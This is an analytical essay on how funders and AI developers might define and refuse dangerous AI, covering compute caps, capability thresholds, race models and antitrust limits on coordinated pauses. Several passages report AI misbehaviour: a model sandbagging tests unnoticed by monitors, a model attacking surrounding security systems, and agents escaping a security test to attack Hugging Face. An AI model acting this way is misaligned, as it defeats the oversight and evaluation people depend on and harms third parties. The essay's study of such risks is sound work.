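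A compute limit also doesn't cover much useful AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 100,000 times less computing than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A top consumer graphics card of that period would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations.

The right place to set the limit is much less clear. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an estimate that Aguirre cites from the research group Epoch AI. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a worldwide cap of 10^24, a twentieth of that. Aguirre admits that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control of it. He would stop near the level of GPT-4 because stopping gets harder as systems grow more powerful. But people have used GPT-4 since 2023 without a catastrophe, and a cap at either 10^24 or 10^25 would have forbidden it.

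Developers could get around a carelessly written version of the rule by training a new model on the output of an older one, or by starting from an existing model and counting only the additional training. Aguirre would therefore count all the computing used to produce the training data and any earlier networks the model builds on. The rule also needs to define a standard operation to count, because a chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic.

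Better training methods are a more serious problem. Researchers keep reaching the same performance with fewer operations, for instance by choosing the data more carefully or changing the network's design. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose models improved at that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 4 × 10^24 next year and about 10^23 in five years, so a fixed cap would stop covering the systems it was meant for.

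A limit set in dollars would fail even sooner, because the same study found that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year. If both trends held, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $170,000 in five years.

Aguirre suggests lowering the cap to keep up, but it would then cover more and more small projects. He also accepts that enough carefully built networks, connected in the right way, might together become superhuman while each stayed under the cap. He thinks such a system would at least be easier to manage than one giant network, because people could read the messages between its parts.

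### Measured capability

Another approach is to refuse any system that can do some specified dangerous thing. The 2025 public statement against superintelligence defines its target in this way. So does OpenAI's safety framework, which sets capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which the developer requires new safeguards or a stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the two conditions for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

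- The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

This definition covers any model with the specified ability, however it was trained, so a developer can't escape it by using a more efficient training method. A weak model is exempt, even if training it took a lot of computing.

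But a model has to exist before anyone can test it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September. By then somebody had paid for the model, and OpenAI could only delay parts of the remaining work and add safeguards. A funder could limit this problem by paying in stages and testing after each one, but it would still have to pay for the stage in which the dangerous ability appeared.

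The result can also depend on how the tester marks the answers. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the company treats a score of 80% as a warning sign. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. Counting them as correct is more sensible here, since someone might find a way around the refusals, but it credits the model with answers it may not know.

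OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or additional training may bring out more. It also found that when testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A high score is therefore much better evidence of an ability than a low score is of its absence.

### Autonomy, planning and generality

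In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) try to define dangerous AI by its traits rather than its size or test scores. They call these traits "Property X", and they include acting like an agent, planning far ahead and understanding how to gain influence in the world. They argue that danger comes from high Property X combined with high capability.

They compare this to power generation. A country harms the climate when it produces a lot of energy and emits a lot of carbon per unit, so it can use less energy or switch to cleaner sources. Likewise, a funder could keep paying for very capable AI as long as it stayed low in Property X. They expect such systems could still help with drug discovery, diagnosis and fusion power. The main losses would be in work that needs great autonomy or long-term planning, such as military operations and autonomous scientific discovery.

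Their ratings show how the definition differs from a limit on computing power. They rate AlphaFold and Tesla's self-driving software "none/low", and ChatGPT as it was in 2023 "low/medium". They rate GATO, an experimental Google DeepMind model that could play games and control a robot arm, "high" because it planned and acted across many kinds of task. GATO was not very capable, so a funder using Property X alone would have refused a fairly harmless system.

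The weakness of this approach is that, as Matteucci and colleagues acknowledge, the cluster has no agreed definition and nobody can yet measure it directly. They believe experts would mostly give similar ratings, but offer only their own ratings as an illustration. They also consider the evaluation too demanding to apply to every system, so they would use computing power and other signs of high capability to decide which ones to examine.

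A developer could also get a low rating for a model and raise its autonomy later. Aguirre notes that a fairly simple program can turn a language model into an agent by feeding the model's output back to it and letting it use other software. So the rating has to cover the whole system, including whatever the developer plans to build around the model.

### Purpose or use

A funder can also refuse to fund AI for particular purposes, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This works well for a company that makes a single product. It also excludes almost nothing harmless, which is one reason much regulation focuses on products and uses. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has separate rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring.

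Defining the technology by its purpose works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose when it is funded. The developer can truthfully describe the project as an office assistant, and a customer can later use the same model to attack a hospital's computers. Whether the restriction holds then depends on safeguards that operate after release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, leaving about one in twelve for the company's other safeguards to catch.

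A limit on use also has no effect on harm that occurs without a malicious user. The break-ins in Anthropic's security tests happened during legitimate work.

### Classifying GPT-6 Astra

The table shows how a funder would have classified Astra under each definition. The 80% limit on ARC-AGI-3 is hypothetical.

| Definition | Would it cover Astra? | When could a funder have known? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 training operations | Almost certainly | Before training |
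| OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Yes | Once the model existed |
| More than 80% on ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on the test set-up | Once the model existed |
| High Property X | Probably | Partly before training, from the developer's plans |
| Forbidden purpose | No, though some uses would be forbidden | Before training, if the purpose never changed |

The answer for computing power has to be inferred, because the training section of OpenAI's system card gives no figure. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips, which OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed. If the number is right, the training almost certainly crossed the line of 10^25 operations. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. Even 100,000 A100s running at a third of that speed would have reached 10^25 operations in about 12 days.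 GPT-4 crossed the same line more than three years earlier, so a funder who used it would have refused both models and could not have told from it that Astra was the more dangerous.

The Critical designation distinguishes them, although testers disagreed about part of the evidence. OpenAI gave Astra a browser's source code, standard research tools and a goal, but no ideas from its experts. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

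The two tests used different targets, and Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does. OpenAI's verdict is safer to rely on, because one success proves that the ability exists. The disagreement shows that a single adjective in a capability definition can affect the verdict.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and passes back its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. A funder with an 80% limit would have approved the model if it was tested with the Standard harness and refused it if it was tested with the Provider Adapter.

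Both results are legitimate. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. A limit meant to prevent harm should instead use the highest score anyone can obtain, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would choose whichever set-up worked best.

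That score can rise after training ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company tripled its scores by changing how the test ran, without a new model. A funder who refuses only further training can't prevent such improvements.

A funder who had refused only artificial general intelligence could also have funded Astra. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, despite its near-perfect score. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most real situations lack.

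Matteucci and colleagues wrote three years before Astra, so they did not rate it. By the reasoning they applied to GATO, Astra should rate high. It works across many fields, can pursue a goal for more than a day, and directed up to 64 subordinate agents in OpenAI's security tests. Someone who gave more weight to the pursuit of power might rate it lower. When OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is evidence about how Astra behaves, but Astra is no less able to plan an attack. Before relying on an expert's rating, a funder should know whether the expert is rating a system's behavior or its abilities.

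Classified by purpose, Astra is an ordinary commercial product that OpenAI sells to ChatGPT subscribers and businesses. Because defenders need the same security abilities as attackers, OpenAI limits access to the most advanced ones and expects its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work.

### AI that does AI research

A limited relinquishment, of the kind Kurzweil accepted, could cover only AI that improves itself. This would address the process people fear most, but self-improvement is very hard to define.

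According to the Astra system card, OpenAI measures self-improvement with tasks such as fixing faulty research experiments, speeding up the low-level programs that run on its chips, and training small models more efficiently. Astra solved 78% of the debugging tasks, which were based on bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI still places Astra below its "High" threshold for self-improvement, so a funder who refused only models that reach that threshold would have funded it.

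All of these skills have ordinary uses. A faster chip program makes it cheaper to run a product and to train the next model. In six of the debugging tasks, the model must find misbehaviour, or flaws in the training set-up, without being told what to look for. That is safety research, so refusing to fund automated AI research would also stop some work that could make AI safer.

The same work could nevertheless lead to loss of control. Aguirre wrote in 2024 that people still did most of the work of improving AI, but that AI systems could take over more of it with each generation. He describes the dangerous case as a system that can make very large gains in capability with no human "in the loop", or in ways its designers did not expect. Developers can approach that point gradually, first with AI that suggests corrections to a program, then with AI that runs experiments, and later with AI that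 decides which experiments to run. It is hard to say at which step a funder should stop paying.

None of the four definitions is fully adequate. Automated researchers can do much of their work in small experiments, each far below any computing limit, and may discover methods that make the limit obsolete. OpenAI's test of efficient training, for example, uses a single chip. Capability tests measure separate skills, and OpenAI cautions that success at small-scale training doesn't show that a model could run training at the frontier. ARC Prize is still exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

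A different difficulty with Property X is that a funder who looked only at a developer's products would miss the system that makes them. Matteucci and colleagues discuss a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler in which a highly automated research system produces many narrow tools. The tools would rate low on Property X, but the system would rate higher. Asking about the developer's purpose might not reveal this, because the developer could honestly answer that it wants to make a better product.

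A funder may do better to base its definition on the degree of human supervision, one of the indicators that Matteucci and colleagues list. It could refuse to pay for any project in which AI chooses the next experiment, or changes how a model is trained, without a person's approval. It can write this condition into an agreement before paying. But approval could become a formality once the system proposes changes faster than anyone can understand them, so the agreement would also have to limit the pace of the work.

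### Too broad or too late

A broad definition, such as a limit on computing power, takes effect early enough but rules out many harmless projects. A narrow one, such as a proven ability to attack hardened systems, rules out few harmless projects but may take effect too late. The break-even calculation helps a funder choose between them. If the funder can't distinguish between the projects a definition covers, it has to refuse or fund them all. Refusing is better when their average chance of disaster exceeds the break-even threshold.

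Suppose that 200 planned models would exceed a computing limit and that one of them would end in disaster. The average risk is 0.5%. A funder who puts the loss from a disaster at 99 times the benefit of a harmless model should refuse only when the risk is above 1%, so it should fund them all. If a test can clear 150 of the harmless models, the dangerous one is among the remaining 50. Their average risk is 2%, and the funder should refuse them. But if the test has an even chance of clearing the dangerous model as well, the average risk among the 50 falls to 1%, and refusing them gains nothing. In this invented example, the computing limit alone doesn't justify a refusal, but adding a sufficiently reliable test does.

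This is a reason to use computing power to decide which projects to examine, and tests of capability and autonomy to decide which of those to fund. *Taking control* proposes a similar scheme, with an absolute cap and a lower limit above which companies must provide positive evidence of safety. A funder following this scheme would pay for work up to the lower limit and require the evidence before paying for more.

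Where no reliable test exists, as with automated AI research, the funder has to risk either refusing useful work or funding dangerous work. Starting with the broad definition delays useful products and some safety research, and those losses grow each year the definition stays in place. But the funder can exempt a project as soon as someone develops a good test. If the funder starts with the narrow definition, it may discover the danger only after it has paid for a model that others can copy.

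## How to reckon with rivals who may build it anyway

A funder can define the dangerous technology well, refuse to pay for it, and still achieve nothing if someone else pays instead. Developers often make a stronger objection, that if they don't build it, someone worse will. This claim is about probabilities, and a short calculation shows when it holds.

### The replacement sum

Suppose that a careful developer's system would carry a 5% chance of disaster and a rival's version an 8% chance. If the careful developer builds, the risk is 5%. If it abstains, the risk is 8% multiplied by r, the chance that the rival builds in its place. Abstaining lowers the total risk when:

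r × 8% < 5%, which means r < 5/8, or 62.5%

The threshold is the developer's own risk divided by the rival's. The table varies the two risks, which are all illustrative.

| Own risk | Rival's risk | Abstaining lowers the risk if the chance of replacement is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 6% | 83% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 1% | 8% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 8% | 100% |

A developer that is only slightly safer than its rival should abstain unless the rival is very likely to replace it, while one that is much safer has a real case for building. But developers are poor judges of how much safer they are. As the lawyer Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. If two developers both put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 8%, at least one is wrong.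 If both risks are really 8%, abstaining helps unless replacement is certain.

The sum also assumes that building stops the rival from building. Suppose instead that the rival has an even chance of going ahead anyway, and that its system could still cause a disaster. If the two risks are independent, the total risk from building is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%. Abstaining carries a risk of at most 8%, even if the rival is then certain to build, so it is safer. With these figures, abstaining is safer whenever the rival would have more than about a 39% chance of building despite the developer's going ahead. Several companies already build frontier models side by side, so a developer who uses the objection has to explain how its own model would restrain the others.

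Delay also changes the calculation, because a replacement usually arrives later than the original would have. If the rival needs an extra year and cuts its risk from 8% to 7% in that time, the threshold rises to 71%. If it takes three years and cuts its risk to 5%, abstaining helps unless replacement is certain.

A refusal may also persuade a second developer or a chip supplier to follow its example, which would lower r. A fall from 80% to 60% would reverse the answer in the table's first row. But a refusal also frees up engineers, chips and customers, which could speed up a rival. The effect on regulation is just as uncertain. A developer that stays in the business can show officials what its models do, but officials have less reason to distrust advice from one that has left, because it has no product to protect.

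The sum includes only risks, not benefits. If a developer refuses to build a technology that a rival is likely to build instead, the world still gets most of the benefits and so loses little, though the developer may go out of business.

### Whether AI is inevitable

Anyone who calls AI inevitable is in effect setting r at 100%. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) treats this as technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once work on it has begun. He points out that companies selling AI have an obvious interest in people believing this. He also notes that smartphones seemed a fixed part of teenagers' lives until evidence that they harmed teenagers' mental health led American school districts to ban them.

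The phones show that people can reverse the use of a technology, but they are weaker evidence about development, since manufacturers still make and improve them. Part of Eisikovits's case is also out of date. He cited a 2024 report that AI had had almost no economic impact, but Anthropic alone now takes in about $17 billion a quarter. That much demand makes it more likely that another developer will replace any that leaves.

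"Inevitable" can mean that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, or that somebody will build it soon whatever anyone else does. A refusal that delays it by five years could be worthwhile even if somebody builds it in the end. Eisikovits finds the argument that rivals will build a technology anyway most persuasive for AI weapons, but he thinks people who fully accept it overlook the possibility of agreeing on limits with adversaries.

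### How a race erodes safety

The replacement sum treats each developer's risk as fixed, but competition can raise it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that trade safety for speed:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance places anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
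3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 10, that is a tenth of the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams, and it rarely decides the race. If μ is 1, it equals the whole gap.

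In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team values its own success e more than the rival's. So it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

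s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. At the resulting safety level, no team gains by changing its own level alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or if every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to five cases.

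| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins. Knowing about capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity level of e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety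 level of just 0.2.

This is a problem for the replacement objection, because a team's withdrawal can lower the risk even if every other team carries on. In the simplest case, the risk falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams withdraws and nobody takes its place, and from 50% to zero if one of two does. The remaining teams can be more careful because they have one fewer rival to outrun. But Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same attitude to risk, so their model doesn't cover the case where the most careful team leaves.

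The results rest on the strong assumptions that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that every precaution slows a team down, and that a disaster is never worse than the success of a fully hated rival. Relaxing the last assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a team values a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −4. Each disaster now replaces a success worth 1 with a loss of 4, so cutting safety by ε lowers the team's expected payoff by 5ε/n, and the equilibrium becomes s = 5μ/(e × n). Five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 then take every precaution, whereas under the original assumption they ran an 80% risk of disaster.

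Competition may also affect the kind of AI that developers build. Matteucci and colleagues note that rivalry strengthens the incentive to give systems more autonomy and long-range planning, the traits they consider intrinsically dangerous.

### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the AI companies' position. Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes that the term fits. She wrote in Time in 2023 that in a classic arms race one party could always get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

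Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Pulling in a horse doesn't become wise because other cities are doing it. She objects to people who use the race to justify imposing large risks on others, and who don't try to coordinate because they presume their rivals will never stop.

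Whether she is right depends on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, works this out for two sides with equal chances of finishing first. Winning is worth W, losing to a rival who keeps control of its AI costs W, and a loss of control costs both sides D. If nobody builds, nothing changes. Call the chance of losing control q. If the rival holds back, building is worse than holding back when:

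q > W/(W + D)

This is the earlier break-even formula, with the gains from winning in place of the technology's benefit. The table uses W = 1 and D = 9, so the threshold is 10%.

| What the two sides do | Average result for us if q is 5% | Average result for us if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only we build | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

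At 5%, each side does better to build no matter what the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but to build if its rival builds, since −1.8 is better than −2.6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

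The essay answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. That would be right if losing control were only as bad as winning is good. Ash's point about secrecy is stronger. A country can't retaliate if its rival secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it. Some leaders also won't accept that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W). One reader of the essay observed that whether a leader dies of old age could depend on how quickly superintelligence is built. A leader who cares mostly about that may value winning so highly that the race remains a prisoner's dilemma even when the risk of doom is very high.

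Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a similar condition in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Finishing first is worth A, finishing second is worth B, and the shared harm from the extra danger is c. A country that develops normally has a chance x of beating one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%, the left-hand side is 20, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 20, and the countries could sustain mutual restraint if it is above.

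They then add the money that AI earns before AGI arrives. Suppose that the shared cost is 29 and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable only while accelerating earns less than 1 extra per round. An income that is small compared with the final prize of 100 can therefore break up an agreement, because a country earns it every round until AGI arrives.

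Real rivals are seldom equally advanced, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap between a leader and a laggard. When the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than disaster, both race. In another case, a leader that is likely to win and fears disaster does best to pause, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A leader considering a refusal may therefore find that pausing is in its own interest even if it doesn't stop the rival. The model, which has not been peer reviewed, sets the risk of disaster at 15% from racing and zero from pausing. The 15% is close to the mean estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers but three times the median.

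### How close the rivals are

If the leading developer stops and the others continue at their current pace, the runner-up will eventually reach the leader's present level. The time this takes is roughly the longest delay that one developer's refusal can cause.

The delay from one company's refusal appears to be short among the American leaders. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June in response to export controls. By 29 July, according to Fortune (2026), US officials had found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the model's full release. On that evidence, if Anthropic had refused to build its two models, such capabilities might have arrived only a couple of months later. If each year of delay lowers the rival's risk by one percentage point, a two-month delay raises the threshold in the replacement sum only from 62.5% to 64%.

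Test results can also be used to estimate how many months a rival is behind. Felstead reports that the research organisation METR has found that the length of software task AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. A rival whose best model can complete tasks half as long as the leader's is therefore about four months behind, and one whose model can complete tasks a quarter as long is about eight months behind. The same method works for Chinese developers and for open models, whose files anyone can download. Their lag limits how long the American leaders could delay a capability by jointly refusing to build it.

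The true delay could be longer than the lag if lagging developers benefit from the leader's work, which Abraham and colleagues think is plausible. A rival that copies the leader's methods would slow down once it had nothing new to copy.

Spending gives a rougher comparison. Roussel and colleagues recount that Alibaba's chief executive announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the October 2025 public statement against superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the plan as evidence that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about four times as much on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alibaba is only one Chinese company, and not all of the American spending goes to AI. Even so, a plan of that size could not quickly replace what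 the American companies would withdraw.

China's intentions are harder to know. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, said in August that a regulator for AI would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American sprint could provoke China into racing, and could also lead to war or loss of control of the AI. If Sacks is right, r is close to 100%, though the replacement would still arrive late. But American restraint might lower r if Rendall and colleagues are right.

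The commercial pressure is easier to measure. Anthropic has promised payments averaging about $5.8 billion a month over the next twelve months, slightly more than its revenue in the third quarter. It would still earn money from its existing models if it paused training, but it has little room to lose customers to a rival with a better model.

According to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, from the French technology site Clubic, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the market already rewards caution because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is reasonable for faults that hurt the customer, but it doesn't apply to dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as a model that attacks a company its user has never heard of.

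AI companies can sometimes pause despite competition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

### Whether competition law lets rivals hold back together

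Rivals who would each hold back if the others did could agree to stop, but that agreement may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

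Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But a developer's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

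The risk depends on how the developers design the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The table lists the proposal's four versions alongside Felstead's view of the law.

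| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High, because a court may condemn it per se |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| A law requires the tests and the pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

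A plaintiff trying to prove an agreement would use the same features that would make a joint pause believable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties. Developers can reduce this legal risk by agreeing to something other than a pause. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. But the second promise gives no company any assurance that the others will slow down.

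Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and that existing doctrine protects them. Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing, while they worked together on cleaner engines, not to do better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a protective one, but the case still shows that a regulator may punish an agreement to limit technical progress.

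### What the companies asked for in 2026

In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that it expected to slow or pause its own if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI took a different position the same week, saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included OpenAI researchers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. Fortune describes the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague.

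Dario Amodei asked for legal protection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with other governments. The limits could apply to computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The evaluators need no agreement between competitors, but he wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours.

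The companies did not all want the same thing. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Talking about safety and agreeing to slow down are legally very different, so Lehane could be right and a coordinated slowdown could still require an exemption.

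Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks they want barriers that keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

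A slowdown could help the companies that are already ahead, even if their fears are sincere. The terms of an agreement are better evidence of whether it would do so than the companies' motives. A limit that binds only the largest training runs, and that outsiders can inspect, would give the leaders much less protection from newcomers than a rule requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence.

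Current and former officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Officials point to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. But that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and a joint refusal would require such an agreement.

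Competitors have little official guidance on collaboration. According to the blog post *The “Safety” Cartel*, the authorities withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by August 2026. Companies can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

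None of this prevents a developer from stopping alone, since a Section 1 case requires an agreement. Anthropic's practical objection is that stopping alone would only change who is in front. With rivals a couple of months behind, the capability would probably arrive almost as soon anyway. But the objection doesn't address how much care the remaining developers would take with one fewer competitor.

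## What earlier refusals show about when restraint lasts

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for its main rival, the Soviet Union. The Soviets responded within a few years by building the largest biological weapons programme in history, yet the American refusal has lasted more than half a century. Other refusals have been much shorter. Biologists ended one after seven months, when most of them agreed to work under strict safety rules instead, and the US government lifted another after three years of dispute over what it covered.

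### Biological weapons

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records President Richard Nixon's decision that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, including those meant only to incapacitate, and confine its biological programmes to defence. This left a loophole, because defensive research could include any "offensive aspects" scientists needed to study to develop a defence. The memorandum also omitted toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but Nixon extended the renunciation to them in February 1970.

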